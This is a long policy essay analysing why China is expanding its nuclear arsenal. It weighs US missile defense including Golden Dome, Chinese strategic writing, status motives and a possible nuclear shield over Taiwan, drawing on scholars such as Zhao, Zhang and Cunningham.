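For thirty years, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the second stage of the feared attack largely hypothetical. The treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, banned both from building a nationwide missile defense. Chinese experts worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for defenses in space, but the United States never built it. In the late 1990s, the United States began planning a more modest system against states such as North Korea, and in June 2002 it left the treaty to build that system.

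The United States put its first interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004 and now has 44, in Alaska and California. Early-warning sensors detect a launch, and a precise radar then tracks the objects in space to try to identify the warhead. The interceptor carries a small vehicle with an infrared sensor. The vehicle destroys the target by hitting it in midcourse, the long stretch of a missile's flight above the atmosphere.

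The midcourse phase gives defenders the most time, but decoys also work best then. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Li and Wu explain that a radar in front of the incoming objects views only their noses, so a cheap decoy has to resemble a warhead only from the front. China objected strongly in 2016 when the United States and South Korea decided to put THAAD, a defense against shorter-range missiles, in South Korea, partly because its radar could view Chinese missiles headed for the United States from behind. It would view North Korean missiles aimed at South Korea from the front. China could make decoys that resemble warheads from both directions, but they would cost more.

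US missile defense could also become more dangerous to China without more interceptors. One example is a radar that the United States planned for Hawaii, though the plan has stalled. Radar measures distance well, while an interceptor's infrared sensor is better at measuring side-to-side position. When both view a cluster of objects from the same direction, it is hard to use the radar's data to direct the interceptor to the right object. A radar in Hawaii would have made this easier by viewing Chinese warheads from the side.

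The number of interceptors could also grow quickly. In November 2020 an American destroyer near Hawaii used an SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-based interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles, to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. The crew expected the launch, and one success under those conditions is weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform in a nuclear war. But the navy can put the SM-3 on dozens of ships, so after the test a Chinese planner could no longer assume that China's missiles would face at most 44 interceptors.

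American governments said throughout this period that the homeland missile defense system was aimed at North Korea. Wu (2015) nevertheless called US missile defense the biggest challenge to China's deterrent. The American assurance is hard to prove because of geography: interceptors that can reach a missile from North Korea can also reach one from China. Li and Wu note that some American scientists, including the physicist Richard Garwin, had proposed avoiding this problem by hitting missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the rocket is still burning. An interceptor on a ship or at a nearby base can reach a North Korean missile in that time, but not one launched from deep inside China. The United States chose the midcourse design instead, and so gave up a way to make its assurance believable. It may have had good technical reasons, so the choice doesn't prove that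 it had China in mind.

Chinese experts also wanted the United States to say whether it accepted that China could retaliate against it. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote some who expressed distrust when Washington would not give a clear answer. Glaser and Fetter see a central choice in US nuclear strategy in whether to try to keep and improve the ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack, and they advise against trying.

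### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defense, first called the Iron Dome for America and later Golden Dome. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) describes a layered system on land, at sea and in space. It is meant to protect the United States, its allies and its deployed forces against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, aircraft and drones, launched from anywhere by any adversary, including peers.

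When the president's 2025 order mentioned peers, the United States abandoned its older explanation that its missile defense was meant for North Korea. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control expert cites Guo Xiaobing, a researcher at a Chinese institute, who noted that the United States had never before publicly said its strategic missile defense was aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Chinese experts had long treated the North Korean explanation as a cover story. After 2025 they could cite the order as evidence, but it came years after China began its silo fields and can't have caused them.

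The most important new element is interceptors in orbit, which would attack missiles in the boost phase. Satellites can pass over China's interior, so distance from the coast would no longer protect missiles launched from silos there. An interceptor that hit a missile before it released its warheads and decoys would destroy them all at once.

Space-based interceptors are very expensive because each satellite spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so many are needed. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars to build and run for 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors, which could engage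 only ten targets at a time.

If China launched dozens of missiles together, it would overwhelm the layer in the CBO estimate. After a first strike, it might not be able to launch that many at once. If the strike had cut communications and the surviving crews fired one by one as their orders came through, a defense that could stop ten missiles at a time might be enough. Like the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, the layer would therefore do much better against what remained of China's force than against the whole of it.

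The administration's figures are far lower. Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has since raised the figure to $185 billion, which SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) says is widely viewed as far too low. Guetlein responds in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) that outside groups take the cost of older systems and multiply it. The CBO says the two sets of figures are hard to compare because the administration has released so little about its design.

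Much of the gap may depend on whether the space-based interceptors are ever built. Defense One (2026) reported that the CBO's total would fall to $448 billion without them, though the system would then not meet the aims of the president's order. Guetlein has told Congress that the boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable.

By late 2026, Golden Dome had produced tests and contracts but no new defenses in service. Its first large tests mainly checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Space Force has chosen companies including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to develop prototype orbital interceptors. Jamison (2026) reports in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* that they are to fly in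 2027. The ground-based Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to join the 44 existing interceptors, passed two important tests after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

Golden Dome may end for lack of money or political support before technical problems stop it. In August 2026 the program's leader warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with money from fiscal 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). The same month a former Pentagon official warned that the program might not outlast Trump's presidency. *Former DoD Official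 Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) lists its close association with the president, its expected cost and partisan disputes among the reasons.

Lamb and Grego think the full system is impossible for the foreseeable future because it would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads, along with decoys and weapons that Russia and China design to defeat it. They note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seventy years without demonstrating that any system can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They expect the existing interceptors to remain unreliable for the next 15 years against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures. If they are right, the 50 percent kill chance in the example is much too high. With a 10 percent chance per shot, six or seven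 of the ten surviving warheads in the second row would get through instead of 0.6.

These doubts don't fully answer the Chinese concern, because the program's leaders have narrowed their first goals. Lamb and Grego report that Golden Dome will focus first on a long-range nuclear missile strike against American leaders and an attack by an emerging missile state such as North Korea. Some experts want a limited defense of this general kind because a complete one is out of reach. They want it to stop small attacks, including a ragged retaliation and a coercive strike by Russia or China with a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. That is more than the 40 warheads that survive a first strike on 400 in the example. A Chinese planner can therefore find the two-stage attack in the American debate without misreading it.

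Planners also have to think decades ahead, because silos and submarines last that long and interceptors may improve. Some Chinese concern is therefore reasonable even if the present system would probably fail. How large the response should be is a separate question, since decoys and better hiding places may be cheaper ways to preserve China's ability to retaliate than hundreds of new warheads.

### A Chinese weapon in orbit

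China may be developing similar technology. In December 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that in an October test a Chinese satellite had fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) identifies the satellite as Shiyan-33, an experimental craft about ten meters long that China launched in March. Nobody has said publicly whether the weapon hit its target. The Pentagon said that it was aware of the incident and that China was developing weapons that threaten American interests.

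There is little independent evidence of the reported test. LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit, reviewed its data and found minor signs of unusual behavior on September 2 and October 27, but said these were not enough to establish a clear link to the test.

If the reports are correct, China might want the weapon for its own missile defense, or to shoot down other satellites, including those Golden Dome would depend on. Shooting down those satellites would help Chinese missiles get through after an American first strike. A working missile defense could instead help China limit the damage from American retaliation, which a purely retaliatory force does not need to do. A single test with an unknown result can't show which use China's leaders intend.

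## What is the evidence that China is reacting to US capabilities?

Chinese planners had good reason to fear a two-stage American attack, but that doesn't prove China built the silos because of that fear. The leaders who ordered the buildup have not published their reasons, so scholars who think China is reacting to the United States rely on indirect evidence: what Chinese strategists wrote, which weapons China chose, when it decided to build them, and what the Pentagon reports about Chinese fears.

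### What Chinese strategists wrote

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) makes the fullest case that China is reacting to US capabilities. It draws on Chinese-language sources to examine debates about the country's security environment and the future of its nuclear strategy among Chinese experts, including civilian arms control specialists and scholars and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The paper found limited evidence that China was giving up its strategy of retaliating only after a nuclear attack. However, it found growing fear that the United States could prevent that retaliation, and concluded that China was changing its forces to make sure it could still strike back.

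"The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma" describes the US-China security dilemma as entangled because conventional and nuclear weapons now affect the same calculations. Chinese strategists increasingly count non-nuclear US capabilities, such as missile defenses, precision missiles and cyber weapons, as threats to China's nuclear forces. Even if the United States put missiles in Asia purely to defend Taiwan, a Chinese planner would still have to ask how many of China's nuclear launchers those missiles could destroy.

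China's conventional buildup also made its planners more anxious about nuclear war. As China's forces in the region grew stronger, some Chinese analysts expected the United States to compensate by threatening limited nuclear strikes. They saw the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review and a new low-yield warhead, the W76-2, as steps in that direction. The Pentagon later reported that by late 2018 China had begun to worry about low-yield strikes on a fleet invading Taiwan. This fear fits the security dilemma only in part, because an invasion fleet is an offensive force.

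China's response also combines nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. Fravel and his co-authors report that China relies partly on anti-satellite, cyber and electronic weapons that can target US missile defense. Acton (2018), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States might try to win a conventional battle by attacking radars or communication systems that serve both China's conventional and nuclear forces. China could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. Acton thinks cyber operations are especially risky and that China seems particularly concerned about them.

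*PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a survey by the American research organization CNA of work published mainly between 2017 and 2022, also reports that many Chinese authors thought the balance that had let China keep a small deterrent was becoming fragile. In 2018 Li Bin and Hu Gaochen wrote that China's nuclear forces lacked "redundancy" and that this might tempt the United States to make nuclear threats. In 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of the tabloid *Global Times*, publicly called for 1,000 warheads. Several Chinese experts objected, but censors left the article alone, which suggests that the size of the arsenal was open for discussion.

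None of these writers is known to have made the decision, and the leaders who could have made it have said much less. At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for a strong system of strategic deterrence but didn't announce a new strategy. Xu Qiliang, then leaving office as a vice chairman of the commission that runs the military, recommended "asymmetric balancing", which suggests offsetting a stronger rival without matching it weapon for weapon. Both statements are consistent with the argument that China is reacting to US capabilities, but neither man said American weapons were the reason for the silos.

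### What the weapons suggest

So far, China has mostly acquired what a state needs if it only wants to retaliate: missiles that survive an attack, sensors that detect one, and ways of getting warheads through defenses. A state that hopes to win a nuclear war also needs enough accurate weapons to destroy most of the enemy's arsenal, effective defenses of its own, and a range of smaller nuclear weapons for limited strikes.

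The silo fields are the most important example of China reacting to US capabilities. They lie beyond the range of American conventional missiles, so the United States would have to use nuclear weapons to attack them, leaving fewer for China's mobile missiles. Chinese military writers debated the merits of silos before outsiders found the fields. Some authors associated with the Rocket Force's engineering university preferred mobile missiles, while others wanted a mix of road, rail and silo launchers and urged faster work on silos. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* called mobile missiles the main direction of development but said silos could complement them.

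China has also worked on weapons suited to evading defenses, such as the glider it tested in 2021. The Pentagon's 2022 report gives some support to the argument that China is reacting to US capabilities. The Pentagon said China was developing advanced gliders and an orbital delivery system partly because of long-term concerns about US missile defense. It also recognized that China worried about keeping the United States vulnerable to retaliation, and attributed that worry to US progress in missile defense, conventional strike, low-yield warheads, space surveillance and cyber weapons.

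The Pentagon has little reason to invent a defensive motive for a rival, so its acknowledgment of China's fears is good evidence that they are real, but weaker evidence that they caused the whole buildup. The same report said the gliders and the orbital system were also meant to match the quality of other countries' future missiles.

Some American officials have inferred a more aggressive purpose from the silos. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2021 that China was heading toward a de facto first-strike capability. *Raising the minimum* (Goldstein, 2022) calls this a gross exaggeration because China has no real prospect of destroying American missile submarines. *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) warns that inferring motives from capabilities encourages worst-case assumptions, especially when Americans project their own strategy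 onto China. The warning applies to reassuring inferences too, since a retaliatory force can also serve as a nuclear shield.

China's nuclear doctrine provides a little more evidence. Cheng finds that China still appears to follow no first use in its doctrine and operations, although its leaders would probably consider abandoning the policy if they faced an existential threat. Cheng also thinks launching on warning would make China's nuclear force more likely to survive. If China were preparing to use nuclear weapons for coercion, one would expect tighter links between its nuclear and conventional planning, but outsiders have found little evidence of them.

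Even scholars who favor the argument concede that some of the new weapons fit it badly. China's missile submarines are noisy enough that some Chinese experts have proposed using them only for training, yet in 2023 the Pentagon reported that China was building more. The longer-range JL-3 missile makes this less puzzling, because it lets submarines stay in better-protected waters near home. Bombers are harder to explain, because they do little to ensure that China can retaliate against the United States, though they may help deter neighbors. It is also odd that China is expanding its force of liquid-fueled DF-5s, which are probably less likely to survive an attack than its newer solid-fueled missiles.

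Submarines and bombers carry about 92 of the estimated 620 warheads, or roughly 15 percent, so the exceptions are a fairly small part of the arsenal even after adding the DF-5s. They still show that preserving a second strike was not China's only criterion for choosing which weapons to build.

### A force built against the main adversary

China's arsenal grew suddenly, although American missile defenses and precision weapons had developed over decades. Zhang tries to explain the timing by arguing that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders consider the main threat. In this account, the United States became more dangerous to China's deterrent partly because its weapons improved and partly because China's leaders began to see it as the main enemy.

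Zhang first cites a 1965 plan, made when China faced both superpowers, to develop four types of missiles in eight years. The DF-2A could reach the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan. The DF-3 was meant to hit Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines, the DF-4 Guam and Moscow, and the DF-5 the continental United States. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat and China changed its priorities. It rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before testing the final design, and the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion.

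By the 1980s China's leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities. They then stopped enlarging the force and producing material for warheads, even though they could barely retaliate against the United States. As late as 1991 China had only four operational DF-5s in silos. This weakness mattered less while the United States was, in Zhang's words, a "quasi-ally". After 2011, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as the main threat, and an arsenal built for Soviet targets no longer seemed adequate. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's size to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. China could then expand without new nuclear tests because it had finished the warhead designs before it stopped testing in 1996.

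If this date is right, several events often cited as causes of the buildup came too late to have set its original scale. The United States published its plans for low-yield weapons in 2018, left the INF Treaty in 2019 and tested the SM-3 Block IIA against an intercontinental target in 2020. These events may still have persuaded Chinese leaders to continue or speed up. The timing also weakens much of the evidence from Chinese writing after 2016, which may describe fears the leaders already shared or justify a policy already under way. Earlier complaints about missile defense and conventional strike are better evidence of what the leaders might have had in mind.

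Zhang's argument does not explain why the two countries became adversaries. Beijing may have feared a more hostile United States, or it may have expected the United States to obstruct its plans for Taiwan. Goldstein thinks both matter, and that China's buildup is meant to ensure that it can retaliate but began because China wanted to keep the option of taking Taiwan without giving in to American nuclear threats. An arsenal can be a response to US capabilities and still serve an aim that the United States and Taiwan would regard as aggressive.

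### Why China did not build up after 1983 or 2002

Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at Carnegie who formerly worked in Beijing, accepts that American capabilities have influenced Chinese planning. But in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he doubts that they are the main reason for the buildup. One of his four objections is that China did not greatly enlarge its arsenal after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after George W. Bush withdrew the US from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

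Zhao argues that American improvements have since been mostly gradual and fairly open, so they cannot easily explain such a large and sudden expansion. China used to introduce weapons step by step, which gave it time to test and improve them, but this time it built three silo fields at once. Zhao thinks that even if planning had begun in response to Bush's withdrawal, that would not explain why China now needed to build so much so quickly. The Heritage Foundation's *China 2035* similarly objects that China kept a minimal deterrent during the Cold War while both superpowers built enormous arsenals.

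Zhang's history answers the objection well for 1983. China was then mainly worried about Moscow, and Reagan's space defenses existed only as a plan. Goldstein adds that in the 1970s and 1980s American strategists considered how to strengthen China's young deterrent against the Soviet Union. The United States offered help with early-warning sensors along the Soviet border. Chinese leaders therefore had little reason to begin an expensive missile program against the United States.

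The reply is weaker for 2002. In Zhang's account, the United States was not yet China's main adversary, and it did not put its first interceptors in Alaska until 2004. China also deployed road-mobile intercontinental missiles later that decade, which made its force less vulnerable without adding many warheads. Some American scholars had expected a larger response. Cunningham and Fravel quote a 2006 prediction by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that growing American capabilities would push Russia and China to make their forces less vulnerable, including by enlarging them. Because this forecast was made well before China built the silos, it deserves more weight than an explanation devised afterward, but it doesn't explain why China waited until about 2020.

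Another difficulty is Wu's conclusion that China's leaders long settled for an uncertain ability to retaliate. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, defended a similarly low standard in 1981, arguing that an attacker is deterred if it believes the victim might retaliate. Jervis and most other theorists who thought nuclear weapons discouraged major war wanted a much more reliable second strike.

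China's arsenal used to be closer to Waltz's standard and is now moving toward Jervis's. The change could still be defensive, but if China's leaders had kept the old standard, they could probably have met it with far fewer than 320 new silos. They may have demanded more certainty because American weapons improved, or they may have become less willing to tolerate risk because political relations worsened. The first explanation would be more direct evidence than the second that China is reacting to US capabilities.

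### Why build silos against missile defense?

Zhao also objects that if missile defense was its greatest worry, China had cheaper ways to respond than building hundreds of silos. It could have concentrated on maneuverable missiles, better decoys, and launches from directions that American radars and interceptors cover poorly. Russia worried about the same defenses and developed unusual delivery systems without massively expanding its silo force. Zhao acknowledges that Russia already had a large arsenal, which the New START treaty limited, so the comparison is imperfect.

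Silos make more sense as protection against the first stage of the feared attack, a disarming strike on the missiles themselves. Zhao agrees that a large silo force may be particularly useful against such a strike. China has also pursued several of the alternatives, including gliders and longer-range submarine missiles, so it did not have to choose between them and silos.

The protection is limited if China waits for the attack to land. Suppose each of the 320 new silos holds one missile with one warhead, and the United States aims two warheads at each silo. Suppose also that each attacking warhead has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target, a figure made up for illustration. Then 4 percent of the silos survive, leaving China with about 13 missiles. Under the earlier assumptions about the 44 American interceptors, two or three of the 13 warheads would get through on average.

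If China instead launched all 320 missiles on warning, before the attack arrived, about 310 warheads would get past the same interceptors. Silos suit this posture because their crews can launch quickly and receive orders through relatively simple command systems. Goldstein cites researchers at a Chinese naval academy who noted both advantages in a study of American silos, along with accuracy and lower cost. China's new satellites and radars therefore help explain why it might build silos that would be vulnerable if it waited for an attack to arrive before launching.

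Even if China did not launch on warning, the United States would have to use up warheads to destroy the silos. Zhao's objection is strong against the claim that China built the silos mainly to overcome missile defense, but much weaker against the claim that China wanted to survive an attack by accurate nuclear weapons and then get past the defenses.

### Surprised experts and official denials

Zhao also points out that many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the buildup. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior specialists, including military ones, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible and implying that modest improvements would be enough. Zhao reports from private conversations that many experts still do not understand the military reason for the expansion. If the threat from American weapons were obvious, the people who studied it most closely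 should have been less surprised.

CNA's survey shows that concern about the deterrent's vulnerability was common in Chinese writing before the silos became public. Rocket Force engineers had even recommended building more silos, which became part of China's response. But Li, Hu and other prominent experts stressed quality over quantity, and their advice would have supported better decoys or hiding places at least as easily as a huge construction program. Chinese expert writing is therefore stronger evidence that China was worried than that its worries required a response as large as 1,000 warheads.

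The experts' surprise may mean only that the leadership did not consult them. Zhao thinks the departure from tradition must have required intervention from the top. The buildup could still be a reaction to US capabilities if Xi and senior officers acted on fears that civilian experts did not share. But if those experts had little influence on the decision, their writings on missile defense are an uncertain guide to what Xi thought, which weakens the Chinese-language evidence that Fravel and his co-authors rely on.

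When the silos became public, Beijing denied a major expansion and spoke of safety and reliability. Zhao's remaining objection is that if American weapons had forced China to build, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

In October 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese official who later denied the nuclear expansion, said publicly that American land-based missiles in Asia could threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces. According to Liang, Beijing says in its 2025 white paper that it is improving early warning, missile penetration and survivability "in response". That explanation is much closer to the argument that China is reacting to US capabilities than its earlier talk of safety and reliability, but it came four years after the silos became public and does not mention how many warheads China wants.

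Beijing might hide a buildup driven by fear for the same reasons it would hide one meant for coercion. Admitting a rapid expansion would have made its claim never to join an arms race harder to defend, and might have encouraged the United States to expand too. China's official language also made denial easier. Arms Control Association's *The Security Paradox in China-U.S. Relations* points out that Beijing has not defined the minimum force it says it needs, so it can raise that minimum without changing its public position. The denial does not support every version of the ambition argument, because a state building silos for prestige would have had more reason to advertise them.

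### Missile defense alone and US capabilities as a whole

Missile defense alone is a poor explanation for the scale of the buildup. The United States still has only 44 homeland interceptors, and Golden Dome came too late to cause the original expansion. Missile defense is a much better explanation for China's interest in gliders, unusual flight paths and attacks on satellites. It may also have led planners to want a larger reserve in case American defenses improved.

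The argument is stronger when it includes the full range of American capabilities. Accurate nuclear weapons help explain why China wanted to give the US more targets to hit and to be able to launch faster. Conventional missiles help explain why it put the silos so far inland, and surveillance makes mobile launchers a less reliable alternative to silos. Together with Zhang's account of a new main adversary, these threats explain much of the new force's design and some of its timing. They don't explain why China needed three silo fields at once or a thousand warheads, and they only poorly explain the bombers and the additional DF-5s.

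Zhang expects the final size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on the defenses and counterforce weapons the United States builds. This claim can be partly tested. If the United States clearly limited both and China kept expanding at the same pace, the argument that China is reacting to US capabilities would be weaker. The test could take years, because Beijing would have to believe the limits would last, and construction already under way might continue for unrelated reasons.

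Zhao's disagreement with the reaction argument is also narrower than the four objections suggest. In a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao wrote that China's nuclear program is "in a sense" a reaction to China's perceptions of threat, above all a fear of American power. A government with that fear might want more missiles even if no particular American weapon had improved.

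## Is China seeking status, parity or freedom to use force?

The argument that China is reacting to US capabilities doesn't explain all of the buildup, and ambition might account for the rest. In April 2025 a panel at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* considered whether Beijing wants an arsenal it can use aggressively, mainly wants to raise its standing as a great power, or only wants forces that would survive an attack. The agenda also left open whether the answer should affect American policy at all.

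### Status

Chinese leaders from Mao onward have linked nuclear weapons to their country's status. *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* (Lee and Lee 2025), a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, collects some of their statements. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries "look down upon us because we don't have atomic bombs". Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without its bombs China could not have been called a major power with significant influence. Jiang Zemin in 2002 and Hu Jintao in 2011 wanted missile forces that matched China's standing as a great power. In 2016 Xi Jinping called the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, a strategic pillar of the country's great-power status.

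These statements are good evidence that status matters to China's leaders, but they don't explain the speed of the buildup. Jiang and Hu spoke in much the same terms as Xi but kept a small arsenal. China had about 178 warheads in 2011, of which about 40 could reach the continental United States, according to an estimate that Lee and Lee reproduce.

A defender of the status explanation could answer that Jiang's formula ties the size of the force to China's rank, so a China that considers itself America's equal would want a much larger force. Lee and Lee consider a similar argument but find it insufficient, because China's national power grew steadily while Xi's emphasis on nuclear weapons jumped. The jump would make sense if Beijing decided around 2015 that it had joined the top rank. But Cheng reports that Chinese writers still call China a "medium nuclear power" and call only the United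 States and Russia great nuclear powers. Cheng looked for a growing body of Chinese writing that claims the higher title for China and did not find it.

Lee and Lee also argue that China's buildup started too early to be explained by fear of the United States. In their view, the rivalry did not really deepen until Donald Trump took office in 2017, yet Xi had already made the missile corps a full military service and begun spending more on nuclear weapons. They dismiss the Obama administration's earlier "pivot to Asia" as largely hollow, but Beijing may have seen it differently. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as the main threat after 2011, the year Obama announced the pivot.

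Status does better at explaining some of the weapons. The United States and Russia both have a nuclear triad, meaning weapons on land, at sea and in the air. China first displayed a full triad at the September 2025 parade, and a wish for equal rank could account for its bombers. The same wish could account for China's lead in land-based launchers, which are the part of an arsenal that foreigners can see. But a government afraid of attack might also build extra silos to absorb the attacker's warheads.

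China's desire for status can also encourage restraint. China wants other countries to regard it as a responsible nuclear power, and Cheng notes that it has tied its no-first-use policy to that reputation. It proposed a no-first-use treaty in 1994 and a further initiative in 2024. Abandoning the policy would weaken that reputation.

In *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, describes four ways to understand Chinese nuclear policy: as a display of moral superiority, a calculated answer to some threat or goal, part of a drive to accumulate national power, and a search for great-power status. Ford thinks only the first points toward restraint, and concludes that China will probably keep expanding its arsenal and become more interested in using it for coercion. The forecast of expansion is plausible, but it reveals little about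 motives, because the second explanation includes a China that builds out of fear of American weapons. Ford also sees similarities to Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, another rising power obsessed with its rank, but scholars also disagree about whether fear or ambition drove Germany.

### A nuclear shield for Taiwan

The claim that China wants freedom to use force can be true even if China never fires a nuclear weapon. In *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Ellis (2025) argues that a larger arsenal could keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

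China has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and Xi said in 2019 that it reserved the option of "all necessary means", including against outside intervention. The United States is the outside power that matters most. If American forces were losing a conventional war near Taiwan, a president might threaten to use nuclear weapons. That threat would have been somewhat credible against the Chinese force of 2010, which could not be sure of landing even one warhead in retaliation. Against a force with hundreds of missiles, some of which would survive an American strike or launch before it landed, the president would be risking many American cities. The threat would then be hard to believe, so the war would stay conventional and close to China's own bases. A president who expects this may decide not to intervene.

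When neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller one. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. It applies to any two countries whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, whatever their reasons for building them.

The United States would also need help from allies, especially the use of their bases. Ellis expects a larger Chinese arsenal to make allies doubt that Washington would put its own cities at risk for them. Lee and Lee make this doubt central to their account, with case studies of the Philippines, Japan and South Korea. They argue that Beijing's main aim is to weaken its opponents' will and their trust in American protection, rather than to win a nuclear exchange, so that it can get its way without fighting.

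Intercontinental missiles are poorly suited to answering a small nuclear attack. If the United States used one low-yield weapon on a Chinese invasion fleet, China might have to choose between striking the American homeland, which would invite a much larger attack, and not responding at all. The DF-26 could give it another choice. Its crews can switch between conventional and nuclear warheads in the field, and Ellis describes it as the first Chinese nuclear missile precise enough for use against American forces in the region. With a low-yield warhead, it would let China respond to a limited strike with one of its own, and would also make it easier for China to threaten a limited first strike.

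Outsiders do not know whether China has a suitable warhead. According to Cheng, the Pentagon's 2024 report cited a 2017 Chinese defense-industry publication indicating that China had developed a lower-yield weapon for battlefield targets. But in 2021 two American specialists, Phillip Saunders and David Logan, thought China was unlikely to adopt tactical nuclear weapons, partly because its warhead designs were too heavy. Over four decades, American intelligence agencies repeatedly worried that China would soon build a tactical arsenal, but it did not. In 1988 China tested a neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but never deployed it.

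Cheng judges that China is now probably giving more thought to low-yield nuclear weapons, both to deter the US from using its own and to have more options in a war over Taiwan. But Cheng found no increase in exercises with nuclear-armed DF-26s and no public warning that China would answer a small nuclear strike in kind. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so the lack of any announcement is some evidence that China is not yet relying on low-yield warheads.

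Some Chinese strategists have argued almost explicitly for using nuclear weapons as a shield. Cheng quotes a passage that calls for both precise tactical nuclear weapons and more destructive strategic ones, to deter "the conventional invasion or armed intervention by a nuclear rival". American help for Taiwan would be that kind of intervention. Chinese writers disagree about this, though. Cui Maodong, of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, rejected calls for low-yield weapons because Mao had held that nuclear weapons were not for the battlefield. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general, suggested that China might want nonstrategic weapons to have more ways to respond to a nuclear attack. His proposal is still about retaliation, not deterring a conventional intervention.

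### What Cunningham found

Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, used Chinese military texts and more than 200 interviews to study how China seeks leverage in conventional wars. Her findings are the best evidence against the stronger versions of the shield argument. She explains them in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an interview about a book of the same name.

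China has had good reason to adopt nuclear coercion before and decided against it. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, its officers debated "limited nuclear deterrence", which would have used tactical nuclear weapons to give China more options during a conventional war. The Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996 made the need for such options more urgent, because China's conventional forces were much weaker than America's. According to Cunningham, China's leaders found threats of nuclear first use unacceptable and turned to conventional missiles instead. They added offensive cyber operations after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. One missile officer wrote a dissertation suggesting that China could detonate a nuclear weapon in space if a war over Taiwan was going badly, but China later developed non-nuclear anti-satellite weapons.

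Leaked teaching materials from the missile force also suggest that China has done little to integrate its nuclear and conventional planning. The materials discuss nuclear signals and lowering the threshold for nuclear use, but contain no plan for a first-use campaign if the enemy ignored the signals. China planned to pressure an opponent with conventional missiles, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons, and to keep nuclear weapons for retaliation. Cunningham thinks the main purpose of the present buildup is to make China's ability to retaliate more secure, and that China has not necessarily decided to rely mainly on nuclear weapons for leverage in a conventional war.

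The leaked texts describe the force as it was before the buildup, and Cunningham acknowledges that outsiders lack good doctrinal material from the past two decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon under President Biden and co-hosted the interview, also objected that civilian leaders, unlike military officers, can change the no-first-use policy and would be in charge during a crisis. If Xi thought the regime might fall, he could order a first strike whatever the manuals said. Cunningham answered that a missile force that follows the policy has less room to develop first-use plans. It could still launch first, but it would have to depart from its protocols and training.

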